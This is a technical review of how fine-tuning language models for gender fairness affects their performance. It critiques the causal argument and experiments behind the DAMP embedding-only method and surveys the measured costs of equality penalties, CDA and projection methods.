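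The rule also holds only for small parameter changes, and fine-tuning may make large ones. Su and Zhang (2026) tested an even simpler approximation, based on slopes alone, in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?* In models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, its predictions of how small parameter changes affect remembered facts had correlations of 0.974 to 0.998 with the actual effects. Yet five predictions of forgetting that they based on it failed on new data. In the smallest model, forgetting a fact took a parameter change about 18 times larger than any on which they had checked the approximation. Adding curvature does not remove this weakness. The derivation explains why large corrections should do disproportionately more damage, but it cannot predict the loss from a long fine-tuning run.

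### Conflicting gradients and oversized steps

Researchers often blame gradient conflict when a model trained on several tasks performs poorly. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the cosine of the angle between them is negative, so that a step that helps one task tends to hurt the other. An equality term and a language-modelling loss look like an obvious example of this conflict.

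At a pre-trained minimum, however, the language-modelling gradient is zero, so it cannot conflict with the regulariser's gradient. A conflict develops as the parameters move away from the minimum, and it grows until the two gradients cancel. In the quadratic example, they cancel exactly at Δ = −λH⁻¹g, the best compromise for the chosen λ. Directly opposed gradients at the end of training therefore indicate a trade-off rather than a fault in the training.

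Yu and colleagues agree that conflict between gradients does no harm by itself, but they expect harm when the curvature is also high and one gradient is much larger than the other. Each step then mostly follows the larger gradient, and the curvature makes the favoured task gain less and the other task lose more than expected from the slopes alone. A very large λ could create these conditions by making the equality gradient dominate.

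Their method, PCGrad, removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. If g₁ and g₂ conflict, it replaces g₁ with

g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) g₂

and treats g₂ in the same way. By their own theorem, this procedure can stop short of the best solution if the gradients become exactly opposed, though they consider that unlikely with the noisy gradients of real training. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) adds that PCGrad depends heavily on projecting the gradients in random order, which suggests that removing the conflicting part may not always be right.

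Steps that are too large can do damage even without a conflict. Gradient descent on a quadratic loss is stable only if the learning rate, which scales each step, is below 2 divided by the curvature. For the steep parameter in the example, the limit is 0.02. At a learning rate of 0.03, each step multiplies that parameter's displacement from its optimum by 1 − 0.03 × 100, or −2. A displacement of 0.001 grows to about 1 in ten steps, and the loss rises by more than 50. The flat parameter is stable at the same learning rate.

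*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) reports that even adding random noise to a model's parameters raised its perplexity, although noise has no objective that could conflict with the model's original training. The same amount of noise did more harm to models that had been pre-trained for longer, and fine-tuning did more harm at higher learning rates. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) connects the learning rate's effect on forgetting to sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss rises around the model's current parameters. When a debiasing run degrades a model, the cause may therefore simply be too high a learning rate.

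### Narrow data

If fine-tuning measures the language-modelling loss on the text that matters, freezing some of the parameters to protect the model cannot lower the minimum increase in that loss needed for a given reduction in bias. Any change that is possible with some parameters frozen is also possible with all of them free, so the minimum increase is no higher when all of them are free.

In the two-parameter example, freezing the steep parameter means the flat one must move by the full −0.2. This raises the loss by 0.020, slightly more than the 0.0198 when both are free to move. If the flat parameter is frozen instead, the steep one must move by −0.2, which raises the loss by 2.0.

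Freezing the flat parameter must be compared with leaving both parameters free at the same bias reduction, not at the same λ. In the example, with λ = 0.198 and both parameters free, bias falls by 0.2 and performance by 0.0198. With the same λ and the flat parameter frozen, performance falls by only 0.0002, but bias falls by only 0.002 because the model has barely changed. An experimenter who looked only at performance would conclude that freezing had protected the model.

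This argument fails if the fine-tuning text is a poor sample of what the model has to do. Suppose the steep parameter matters for legal prose, but the fine-tuning set consists of short sentences about nurses and engineers. On those sentences both parameters might have a curvature of 1, so training would move the steep parameter as far as the other one, each by −0.1. The table gives the results for a bias reduction of 0.2.

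| Training | Change in first (flat) parameter | Change in second (steep) parameter | Rise in loss on the fine-tuning text | Rise in loss on the text that matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both free, representative text | −0.198 | −0.002 | 0.0198 | 0.0198 |
| Second frozen, either text | −0.2 | 0 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| Both free, narrow text | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.010 | 0.505 |
| First frozen, narrow text | 0 | −0.2 | 0.020 | 2.0 |

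When the fine-tuning text is narrow, freezing the second parameter makes the rise in the true loss 25 times smaller. Someone judging by the fine-tuning loss would instead leave both parameters free, because that loss then rises only half as much. Fine-tuning on representative text protects the model as well as freezing does, without requiring anyone to know in advance which parameter to freeze.

In this example, training without the language-modelling loss has the same effect. Gradient descent on the equality term alone moves both parameters equally and again raises the language-modelling loss by 0.505. Real models can be less affected. Lan and colleagues trained on an equality term alone, and their GLUE averages fell by half a point or less. The example shows how narrow data can make whole-model fine-tuning harmful, but it can't be used to estimate the harm in a real model.

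### Catastrophic forgetting

The narrow-data example is a small case of catastrophic forgetting. Kalajdzievski (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, traces the idea to McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990), who showed that early neural networks forgot an old task when they learned a new one. This can happen even when the two tasks are compatible. A large network usually has many parameter settings that perform equally well on a task, so there is probably one near the old solution that also suits the new task. But training on the new data alone does not favour that setting over others that suit only the new task.

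Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits. They made each new task by choosing a new way to shuffle the pixels and applying it to every image, and they trained a network on one task after another. With ordinary training, accuracy on the first task fell as soon as training on the second began. Training on a mix of examples from all the tasks prevents this forgetting but requires the old data.

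Their alternative, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving each parameter away from its old value θ*:

½ κ Σ Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

The constant κ sets the overall strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the Fisher information, an estimate of how much the first task depends on parameter i. Near a minimum of the loss, it equals the loss's curvature. When the researchers protected all parameters equally, the network retained more of its performance on the first task but could not learn the second properly. When they used the Fisher information to weight the protection, it did well on both.

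The two-parameter example gives the same result. If the penalty weights both parameters equally, narrow text still moves them by the same amount, and the damage from a bias reduction of 0.2 is still 0.505 however large κ is. A uniform penalty can limit the damage only by limiting the debiasing. With weights of 1 and 100 and κ = 1, the damage falls to 0.020.

Ikram and colleagues obtained similar protection in a language model with CrispEdit, which estimates the curvature on Wikipedia text and then removes the steep part of every update. When they taught Llama-3-8B-Instruct 3,000 new answers, ordinary fine-tuning cut its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 73.5 to 50.0. With CrispEdit, the score was 76.0, and the model learned more of the new answers than it did with ordinary fine-tuning.

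With the projection, as few as 100 samples of general text were enough to preserve the model's abilities, while fine-tuning without it damaged them. This suggests that a debiasing run may need only a little general text if that text is used to decide which directions the updates should avoid. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) applies a similar projection to safety training, removing the part of each update that lies in directions important for general ability.

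Protecting the rest of the model can also restrict changes too much. Ikram and colleagues prove that AlphaEdit, an earlier editing method, rules out many directions in which the weights could move harmlessly because the loss is flat. A method that edited only one layer did well with 3,000 new answers but fell behind with 10,000.

The choice of optimiser can make narrow data more harmful. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) studies words that rarely or never occur in the fine-tuning text. Whenever such a word is not the next word, the gradient on its output embedding is p × h, where p is the small probability the model gave the word and h is the model's hidden state. These gradients repeatedly lower the word's logit slightly.

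Under plain gradient descent, a tiny gradient from the penalty would hardly move a parameter. But most language models are trained with Adam or a variant of it, which divides each parameter's average gradient by the gradient's recent typical size plus a small constant ε, normally 10⁻⁸. For a steady gradient of 10⁻⁶, this ratio is 0.99, so the parameter moves almost as far as one with a gradient 10,000 times larger. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ reduces the ratio to 0.01, but the ratio for a gradient of 10⁻² is still 0.99.

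Han and colleagues taught models Korean in eight settings. In seven, they found that raising ε for the output embeddings alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming what the model learned. In the eighth, the model had collapsed. When they fine-tuned on ordinary English instructions instead, most of the forgetting arose elsewhere in the network. Debiasing text is usually English too, but a small set of sentences about occupations omits much of the vocabulary, so it is hard to say how much this mechanism contributes to the performance lost in debiasing.

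In *Towards Understanding Task-agnostic Debiasing Through the Lenses of Intrinsic Bias and Forgetfulness*, Liu, Afshari and colleagues (2024) blame the debiasing data, which they say is usually of lower quality than pre-training text. They argue that a high-quality collection with longer passages would reduce the damage to language modelling. This fits the example, in which better data reduced the damage from 0.505 to 0.0198 with every parameter still trainable.

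Allowing every parameter to change is therefore not enough to explain a loss of performance. It becomes harmful when the fine-tuning loss is a poor substitute for the original objective, when λ forces a larger correction than necessary, or when the optimisation is unstable. Freezing some parameters can compensate for narrow data, but only if they are the right ones. So Liu and colleagues' explanation depends on where in the model gender bias and general language ability lie.

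## Are the transformer layers to blame, as the causal argument says?

Liu and colleagues blame the transformer layers for the loss of performance. They argue that fine-tuning for gender equality changes these layers, that general language ability depends on them, and that correcting only the embeddings would therefore do no harm. They are right that some parts of a model affect more text than others. But their theorem does not show that the transformer layers are at fault, and their experiments cannot rule out other explanations, such as that the equality weight may have been extremely large.

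### The argument

The argument starts from a causal diagram. D is the pre-training data, in which "doctor" appears more often near male words. X is the vector that the embedding layer gives an occupation word, K is the set of parameters in the transformer layers, and Y is the model's choice between "he" and "she". Training on D distorts both X and K. The distortion in X can affect Y directly, or the transformer layers can amplify it, since they use X repeatedly. The distortion in K can also affect Y on its own, for example when the model attends to the wrong word.

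Let f(X, K) be the probability of "she" as a share of the probability of "he" and "she" together. The actual embedding and layers are x and k, and x₀ and k₀ are what undistorted training would have produced. The bias is then the total effect of both distortions:

total effect = f(x, k) − f(x₀, k₀)

Liu and colleagues split this into two parts, using terms from the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the theory of causal inference:

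total direct effect = f(x, k) − f(x₀, k)

natural indirect effect = f(x₀, k) − f(x₀, k₀)

The direct effect is how much the prediction changes when only the embedding is corrected. The indirect effect is the bias that would then remain because of the transformer layers.

An equality term penalises the model's final prediction, so it targets the total effect. Fine-tuning the whole model can reduce that effect by changing X, K or both, and nothing in the term protects the values in K that general ability depends on. Reducing only the direct effect requires no change to K, so Liu and colleagues expect it to lessen bias with no loss of performance.

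The best reason to blame the transformer layers is only implicit in the causal argument. When GPT-2 reads a text, it uses every transformer layer on every word, but it uses the embedding of "nurse" only where that word occurs. A mistake in correcting the embedding should therefore mostly affect sentences about nurses, while a mistake in a transformer layer can affect any sentence.

### What the theorem leaves open

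The split is an identity that holds for any function of two inputs, because it subtracts f(x₀, k) and adds it back. It confirms that someone can change X without changing K, which was already clear because the embedding layer is a separate table.

Correcting the embeddings may still make the model perform worse, because performance depends on X and K together. Suppose someone gave every word the same embedding and left K untouched. The model would treat "nurse" and "engineer" alike, but only because it could no longer tell words apart. In the smallest GPT-2, the embedding layer has about 39 million parameters, nearly a third of the model's total, and much of what the model has learned about individual words must be there. Liu and colleagues' theorem does not prove that correcting the embeddings is harmless, although they infer this from their causal diagram.

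The split also depends on which of the two distortions is corrected first. The table's values of f for "nurse" are invented, except for 0.88, which is roughly the share of "she" in Vig and colleagues' example.

| | Undistorted layers (k₀) | Actual layers (k) |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted embedding (x₀) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Actual embedding (x) | 0.55 | 0.88 |

The total effect is 0.38. If the embedding is corrected first, as in Liu and colleagues' formula, the embedding accounts for 0.28 of it and the layers for 0.10. If the layers are corrected first, they account for 0.33 and the embedding for 0.05. So the embedding is responsible for either three quarters of the bias or about an eighth, depending on the order. The difference of 0.23 is an interaction, the extra bias that appears only when both parts are distorted. When the transformer layers amplify X's errors, they produce this kind of interaction,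 and the formula attributes all of it to the embedding.

For the same reason, the direct effect depends on the transformer layers, although Liu and colleagues say it is independent of them. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 predicts the pronoun from the vector it computes at the word "that". Information about "nurse" can reach that position only through attention in the transformer layers, so in this sentence X can affect Y only through K.

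The split could still be informative if someone measured how much of GPT-2's bias each part causes, but that would require x₀ and k₀, which nobody knows. Liu and colleagues do not estimate the two shares. They cite Vig and colleagues' observation that some of GPT-2's attention heads focus directly on the stereotypical candidate, which suggests that at least some of the bias is in K.

### How DAMP works

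Their own method, DAMP (C4D in another version of the paper), changes only the embeddings of occupation words. For each occupation, it works as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes 500 openings of up to about 15 words, each starting with "the" and the occupation. The procedure skips any word on a list of gendered words, and it stops early once "he" and "she" each have a probability above 0.08 of coming next.
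2. After each opening, the method computes p₁ and p₂, the shares of "he" and "she" in their combined probability.
3. It computes a loss from these probabilities and from the distance between the new embedding x̂ and the original x.
4. The Adam optimiser adjusts x̂ for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.002, while the rest of the model stays frozen.
5. The new embedding replaces the old one.

With logarithms to base 2, the loss is

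loss = average of (1 + p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂) + α‖x̂ − x‖²

The first part is 0 when the model splits the probability evenly between the two pronouns, 0.47 when the split is 12% to 88%, and 1 when one pronoun gets all of it. The second part keeps the embedding close to its original value, and Liu and colleagues set α to 1,000.

Occupations made of several tokens complicate the correction. "Jeweler" and "entertainer" share their second token, "er", so each produces its own corrected embedding for "er", and DAMP uses the average. GPT-2 also uses that token in words unrelated to occupations, so the method changes how the model processes those words too.

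A larger problem arises in turning the theory into a loss. The direct effect is f(x, k) − f(x₀, k), but x₀ is unknown, so Liu and colleagues replace f(x₀, k) with one half, "for the sake of simplicity". In the example above, f(x₀, k) is 0.60, because the distorted layers would favour "she" even with an undistorted embedding. DAMP therefore minimises a gap of 0.88 − 0.50, or 0.38, which is the total effect. This pushes the embedding past its undistorted value until the embedding also compensates for the bias in the layers.

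DAMP and an equality term therefore have the same target, but DAMP has fewer parameters to reach it with. Liu and colleagues say that where DAMP reduces bias less than other methods, this is because it minimises only the direct effect. The shared target undermines that explanation. A more likely reason is that DAMP can change only a few embeddings, and only slightly.

If DAMP does less harm, its choice of openings may also be part of the reason, whichever parameters it trains. The openings contain no gendered words, and both pronouns are usually plausible next words, so the loss rarely penalises a correct inference such as "she" after "my sister". An equality term like Qian and colleagues' does penalise such inferences.

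### Shared input and output embeddings

GPT-2 uses its embedding table both to turn input tokens into vectors and to compute the logits at the end. If DAMP changes the row for "nurse" by Δ, the word's logit changes by h · Δ, where h is the vector for the text so far. This happens in every context, including sentences that mention no occupation. If h had length 50 and Δ had length 0.03 and pointed the same way, the logit would rise by 1.5 and the odds of "nurse" would be about 4.5 times as high. DAMP's bias measure cannot detect this because it compares only "he" with "she", so only the penalty on distance limits the change.

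Sharing the embedding table creates a bigger problem for an equality term that covers many word pairs. One direct way to equalise "actor" and "actress" is to pull their output embeddings together. In GPT-2 these are also their input embeddings, so the model gets worse at telling the two words apart when it reads them. Whole-model fine-tuning can therefore harm the model through the embedding layer, which Liu and colleagues consider safe to change. Bordia and Bowman's LSTM also degraded most when they penalised its input and output embeddings together.

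To test where the damage is, an experimenter could take a model that got worse after whole-model fine-tuning and measure its performance twice, once with only its original embeddings restored and once with only its original transformer layers restored. If the causal argument is right, restoring the layers should recover most of the lost performance. Liu and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Perplexity in four sizes of GPT-2

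Liu and colleagues compared DAMP to an equality term based on the one from Qian and colleagues, and to two projection methods, iterative nullspace projection (INLP) and SentenceDebias. The projection methods remove gender information from the vectors a model computes, without retraining its parameters. The table gives perplexity on WikiText-2.

| GPT-2 size | Untreated | Equality term | INLP | SentenceDebias | DAMP |
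|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 25.2 | 1.09 × 10⁴⁶ | 6.73 × 10¹⁶ | 2.67 × 10¹¹ | 26.3 |
| Medium | 18.5 | 2.05 × 10³² | 1.68 × 10¹⁵ | 157.6 | 36.9 |
| Large | 16.4 | 17.1 | 21.1 | 16.5 | 16.5 |
| XL | 14.8 | 15.5 | 17.7 | 15.2 | 15.0 |

Results from the two larger models give some support to the causal argument. The equality term raised their perplexity by 4.2% and 4.5%, while DAMP raised it by 0.5% and 1.2%.

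The figures for the small model are much harder to believe. A perplexity of 10⁴⁶ corresponds to an average loss of 106 nats per token. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8 nats, and a model that had forgotten everything would be close to that level. A loss ten times higher means that the model gave almost no probability to the actual next tokens. This looks more like runaway training or a faulty measurement than a loss of language ability.

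The results for the two projection methods, INLP and SentenceDebias, make it more likely that the measurement was faulty. Both methods leave the small model's parameters unchanged, yet they also produced enormous perplexities on it. Meade and colleagues applied both methods to the same size of GPT-2 and measured perplexities of 42.5 for INLP and 65.5 for SentenceDebias, compared with 30.2 for the untreated model. They used only a tenth of WikiText-2, but that cannot explain differences of nine and fifteen orders of magnitude. Something probably went wrong with all three comparison methods in Liu and colleagues' experiments on the small model, so the figure of 10⁴⁶ is poor evidence that the equality term damaged the transformer layers.

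DAMP's result on the medium model does not fit the theory well, because perplexity doubled even though K did not change. Liu and colleagues correctly note that DAMP had the lowest perplexity of the methods they compared at this size, but they do not explain why its perplexity was twice that of the untreated model.

A few worse predictions about nurses and engineers could hardly have doubled the perplexity, because doubling it requires an extra 0.69 nats per token on average. If only 1% of the tokens were affected, each would have to add 69 nats. Another possible cause is the shared embedding table. If the new embeddings raised the logits of occupation words until those words took half the probability in every context, every other word would lose half its probability and perplexity would roughly double. Nobody has tested this explanation, and the perplexity figure may be a measurement error.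 If the figure is correct, however, freezing the transformer layers did not protect the model.

### GLUE scores

The equality term also lowered the average GLUE score, from 73.0 to 70.7 for the small model, from 76.9 to 76.0 for the medium one and from 78.5 to 76.5 for the large one. DAMP's averages were 73.1, 76.8 and 78.7, close to those of the untreated models. Liu and colleagues lacked the hardware to test the largest model.

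Most of the falls come from two of the nine tasks. The table shows how many points each contributed to the change in the average under the equality term.

| GPT-2 size | Change in average | From CoLA | From WNLI | From the other seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | −2.36 | −1.42 | −0.89 | −0.06 |
| Medium | −0.91 | −0.51 | −0.94 | +0.53 |
| Large | −1.99 | +0.36 | −2.03 | −0.31 |

WNLI accounts for the whole fall in the medium and large models' average scores. Without it, their averages rise by 0.03 and 0.05 points, and DAMP's lead over the equality term on the large model shrinks from 2.2 points to 0.2.

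If these are development-set scores, as is usual, they come from only 71 questions, and the falls correspond to about 6, 6 and 13 answers. The untreated models also score below 50%, which is worse than random guessing. Memorising the training examples leads to wrong answers on this task. The large model's fall from 44% to 25% may therefore mean that it memorised more, and is weak evidence that it lost any ability to resolve pronouns.

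The small model's CoLA score fell from 29.1 to 16.3, which is more worrying because judging grammar is a general ability. But the large model's CoLA score rose from 55.4 to 58.7 under the equality term and fell to 53.2 under DAMP, and the causal argument gives no reason to expect either change.

Among the other tasks, the clearest loss is on QQP, which tests whether two questions mean the same thing. The equality term lowered accuracy by 4.2 points in the small model and 2.9 in the large one, but by only 0.1 in the medium one. QQP has tens of thousands of development questions, so sampling error cannot explain the larger drops. However, INLP and SentenceDebias lowered the large model's accuracy by 3.8 and 2.8 points without retraining any of its parameters, so the loss in that model was not specific to whole-model fine-tuning.

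The small model's scores may come from two different research groups, which adds to the uncertainty. The rows for untreated GPT-2, INLP and SentenceDebias match Meade and colleagues' results to two decimal places on all nine tasks. Liu and colleagues seem to have reused those numbers, which are averages of three training runs, and run only the equality term and DAMP themselves. If so, some of the small model's fall may come from differences between the two groups' set-ups.

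The untreated medium model also scored 87.71 on QNLI, another GLUE task, exactly the same as the small one. The medium models treated with INLP, SentenceDebias and DAMP all scored above 90. The small model's score may have been copied to the medium model by mistake, in which case the untreated medium model's average is too low.

### How much bias DAMP removed

DAMP's good performance scores matter only if it also removed substantial bias, since a method that hardly changes a model will do little harm. Liu and colleagues tested whether it did on the StereoSet items that concern both gender and occupation, where the ideal stereotype score is 50.

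| GPT-2 size | Stereotype score, untreated | Equality term | DAMP | Language modelling score, untreated | Equality term | DAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55.8 | 54.2 | 49.0 | 89.5 | 59.6 | 89.5 |
| Medium | 53.7 | 51.1 | 46.3 | 71.9 | 58.0 | 71.9 |
| Large | 52.1 | 44.4 | 50.0 | 84.2 | 79.0 | 84.2 |
| XL | 55.1 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 86.0 | 79.0 | 86.0 |

DAMP looks better on both measures, but the test seems to have been very small. Nearly all the percentages for the untreated and DAMP models fit a set of 57 items, with the stereotype score calculated only over those on which the model preferred a meaningful answer. If so, the large model went from 25 stereotypical answers out of 48 to 24 out of 48. The net change was two answers for the XL model and three for the medium one. The medium model's score also moved from 3.7 points above the ideal of 50 to 3.7 points below it, so DAMP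 doubled that model's perplexity without bringing its stereotype score any closer to the ideal.

The equality term pushed the stereotype scores of both larger models past 50, leaving them further from it than before. The models' language modelling scores also fell, by 5 and 7 points. These falls are consistent with the small rises in perplexity, but on 57 items they amount to only three or four answers.

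The SEAT results provide no evidence that DAMP worked. Liu and colleagues report effect sizes of 0.1377 and 0.0029 for the small model on two gender tests and rank DAMP first on both. They give no figures for the untreated model, but Meade and colleagues had already measured its effect sizes as 0.138 and 0.003, so DAMP made no difference to three decimal places on these tests. This is unsurprising because the tests mostly use names, gendered words and general terms about careers and families, and DAMP does not target the embeddings of those words.

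The best evidence that DAMP changes more than a few answers comes from the embeddings. Before treatment, the number of male-associated words among an occupation's nearest neighbours depended strongly on how biased its embedding was. Liu and colleagues found that this relationship almost disappeared after DAMP. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg had shown that earlier methods left it nearly intact, so this result counts in DAMP's favour. However, it does not show that the model's predictions became much fairer, because it concerns only the geometry of the embeddings.

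### How strong was the equality term?

Liu and colleagues say that they used the code from Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues' *REDDITBIAS* (2021), which adapted Qian and colleagues' equality term to the conversation model DialoGPT. The adapted loss has two weights:

loss = λ_LM × language-modelling loss + λ_D × equality term

Barikeri and colleagues tuned λ_LM over values of 0.001 and 0.01, and λ_D over 10, 50 and 100. The equality term was therefore weighted between 1,000 and 100,000 times as heavily as the language-modelling loss. The highest ratio in Qian and colleagues' experiments was 2.

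The difference is even larger at the positions where the new term applies. Qian and colleagues averaged over 223 pairs at every position in the text. Barikeri and colleagues apply their term only where a word from a pair occurs, and average only over the pairs that include that word. If the word belongs to only one pair, the gradient on its logit is 223 times larger for the same weight. A ratio of 1,000 is therefore as strong at that position as λ = 223,000 in the original formula.

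Such a weight could cause severe damage by itself. In the quadratic approximation, doubling the weight quadruples the rise in the language-modelling loss, although the approximation breaks down long before weights of this size. The equality term's gradient with respect to the two logits also stays the same size until they are equal, so large steps can repeatedly overshoot. Because the language-modelling loss would have so little relative weight, almost nothing would stop the rest of the model from drifting.

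Liu and colleagues do not report which weights they used, and the published code does not show them either. In the instructions for Barikeri's *debias_transformers*, the command for the equality term runs a script that searches over settings, and the command specifies no weights. Liu and colleagues may have kept the original search range, chosen other values or used different values for each size of GPT-2. Very large weights would help explain why the small and medium models collapsed, but would make it puzzling that the larger ones lost only about 4%.

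It is equally unclear what text Liu and colleagues used for fine-tuning. Barikeri and colleagues trained on phrases from Reddit comments that annotators had marked as biased, and their gender set had only 1,521 phrases. If Liu and colleagues used the same phrases, they trained the equality term on the kind of narrow text that makes fine-tuning the whole model risky. DAMP, by contrast, used openings that GPT-2 itself had generated.

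The two methods therefore differ in their loss, in the parameters they train, in the penalty for moving away from the original model, and probably in their text. Any of these differences could explain why DAMP did less harm. A test of the transformer layers' role would have to train the embeddings alone in one run and the whole model in another, with the same loss and text, and compare the two at the same reduction in bias.

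Nobody seems to have published a replication of Liu and colleagues' experiments, but later work gives good reason to doubt that changing the transformer layers must degrade a model. For example, Arzaghi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1 with every parameter trainable, and its perplexity barely changed.

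## How large is the measured loss?

In experiments on pre-trained models, the measured loss ranges from none to near-total failure on a single task. The worst results mostly come from penalties with large weights, and several recent experiments on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters found little or no loss. Losses from counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), projection and prompting are poor evidence of the effect of adding an equality term, because none of those methods uses one. Papers in this field nevertheless often cite them as evidence of the same trade-off.

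### Three penalties on a conversation model

Barikeri and colleagues fine-tuned the small version of DialoGPT, which has 117 million parameters and was trained on Reddit conversations. They tried three penalties. The equalising loss, adapted from Qian and colleagues, acts on the probabilities of paired words such as "woman" and "man". The attribute distance loss and the hard debiasing loss act on vectors, wherever a stereotypical word such as "nurse" occurs.

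The attribute distance loss compares the vector for "nurse" with the output embeddings of each pair:

attribute distance loss = Σ |cos(woman, nurse) − cos(man, nurse)|

The sum covers every pair, and "woman" and "man" stand for the two words in each. If "nurse" has a cosine similarity of 0.30 with "woman" and 0.10 with "man", that pair adds 0.20 to the sum. The loss is zero when "nurse" is equally close to both words of every pair.

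The hard debiasing loss adapts Bordia and Bowman's penalty on gender information in the vectors of neutral words. Bordia and Bowman penalised each word's fixed vector in the embedding layer, whereas Barikeri and colleagues penalise the vector that the transformer layers compute for the word in its sentence, so their loss acts on those layers directly. They also do not square the penalty, so its pull does not weaken as the vector approaches neutrality.

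The search covered the same range of very large equality weights for all three penalties. Training lasted only two passes through the 1,521 phrases about gender, which is about 24 to 760 parameter updates, depending on the batch settings.

The researchers then measured perplexity on 6,000 Reddit examples and briefly trained the models on two dialogue tasks. In dialogue state tracking, a model tracks what the user wants, such as a cheap hotel in the centre of town. In response generation, it writes the next reply, which is scored with BLEU-4, a measure of how many short word sequences the reply shares with human replies.

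The equalising loss raised perplexity "drastically", according to the paper, which shows the increase only in a chart. The models mostly kept their performance on the dialogue tasks. Each column of the table gives the state-tracking scores (F1, where 1 is perfect) for a separate copy of DialoGPT, treated for one kind of bias.

| Treatment | Gender | Race | Sexual orientation | Religion (Jews and Christians) | Religion (Muslims and Christians) |
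|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Equalising loss | 0.941 | 0.687 | 0.943 | 0.940 | 0.945 |
| Attribute distance loss | 0.688 | 0.911 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 |
| Hard debiasing loss | 0.940 | 0.944 | 0.947 | 0.942 | 0.881 |
| CDA | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.946 | 0.948 |

Of the 15 models trained with a penalty, 11 stayed within 0.005 of the untreated model, two lost 0.03 to 0.06, and two collapsed. CDA slightly raised the score in all five models trained with it. All the substantial falls were in models trained with a penalty, but twenty models are too few to prove that penalties are riskier than CDA.

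Barikeri and colleagues do not explain the two collapses. The scores, 0.688 and 0.687, are close enough to suggest a common cause. F1 combines the share of correct items that a model finds with the share of its selections that are correct. A model that always answered "yes" would score 0.687 if "yes" were right about 52% of the time. Training on the task may therefore have failed in both cases, leaving a classifier that always gave the same answer. The race-treated model that collapsed on state tracking scored 1.54 on response generation, against 1.58 for the untreated model, so it could evidently still learn to write replies.

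The gender results are also weak because DialoGPT had no statistically significant gender bias before treatment. Barikeri and colleagues measured bias by comparing the perplexity of a stereotyped phrase with that of the same phrase about the other group. After treatment, all four methods tended to produce the opposite stereotype, such as associating "nurse" with fathers. The equalising loss therefore made the model a worse predictor without removing any significant gender bias.

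DialoGPT was significantly biased about religion. Hard debiasing and CDA removed that bias in both religious comparisons. The equalising loss, which raised perplexity sharply, removed it only in the comparison between Muslims and Christians.

### A penalty on search results

*Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models* (Sundararaman and Subramanian, 2022) applies a penalty to a search model that judges whether a document answers a query. The dataset has 819 examples in seven categories, such as careers and child care. Each document comes in a male, a female and a neutral version that differ only in their pronouns, and a fair model should give all three the same score.

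The researchers kept BERT frozen and trained one added layer, which turns BERT's 768-number vector for a query and document into a relevance score z. To the ordinary loss they added

penalty = average of α(z − z′)²

Here z and z′ are the scores of two documents of different genders, and α is the equality weight. Training was on one category at a time, with testing on all seven.

Without the penalty, the male version ranked higher more often than the female one in most runs. The two versions' shares differed by 11.1 percentage points on average. With α far above 2, the gap fell nearly to zero, but the researchers report a "severe degradation" in retrieval. They then chose weights to limit the performance loss to 2–5%, and the gap fell to 5.7 points.

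The 2–5% figure only roughly describes the loss on the six categories each model was not trained on. With the penalty, average accuracy on those categories fell from 69.4% to 67.6%, but the model trained on the cognitive capabilities category lost 7.6 points. The loss was much larger on the training category itself, where average accuracy fell from 91.5% to 76.1%, and guessing would give about 50%.

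The way the researchers paired documents probably explains much of this. As they describe it, the two documents in a pair must differ in gender but may also differ in relevance. When one is relevant and the other is not, the penalty pushes the model to give them similar scores, while the task requires different ones. With a large enough α, the best solution is to give every document the same score, which removes the gender gap but makes the search model useless. Comparing only versions of the same document would avoid this conflict.

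BERT was frozen, so forgetting in its transformer layers cannot have caused the performance loss. A badly designed penalty can seriously degrade performance through a single added layer.

Sundararaman and Subramanian also fine-tuned all of BERT with no penalty. Accuracy on the other six categories was 51.4%, compared with 69.4% for the added layer. The comparison is not exact, because the two setups used different learning rates and numbers of epochs. Still, it suggests that a model fine-tuned in full on a very small dataset can generalise badly even without debiasing.

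### What CDA, projection and prompting cost

Later papers often cite Meade and colleagues as evidence that debiasing damages language models. Their survey covered CDA with Wikipedia sentences, the projection methods INLP and SentenceDebias, and two others:

- Dropout trains the model further on Wikipedia, while randomly switching off more of the network than usual. The idea is to disrupt the associations between words.
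- Self-Debias, a 2021 method, prompts the model to write biased text, then lowers the probability of the words that this prompt made more likely.

The table gives their results for the small GPT-2.

| Method | Perplexity on WikiText-2 | StereoSet language modelling score | Stereotype score for gender (ideal 50) | GLUE average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 91.0 | 62.7 | 73.0 |
| CDA | 35.3 | 90.4 | 64.0 | 74.2 |
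| Dropout | 37.4 | 90.4 | 63.4 | 73.2 |
| INLP | 42.5 | 91.6 | 60.2 | 73.1 |
| SentenceDebias | 65.5 | 87.4 | 56.1 | 72.6 |
| Self-Debias (2021) | 31.9 | 89.1 | 60.8 | – |

Perplexity rose by 6% to 117%, but the average GLUE score improved with three of the four methods tested on it. GLUE can't be used to test Self-Debias, which changes only how the model generates text. CDA and dropout made GPT-2 a worse predictor and also slightly more stereotyped, so greater fairness can't explain their higher perplexity.

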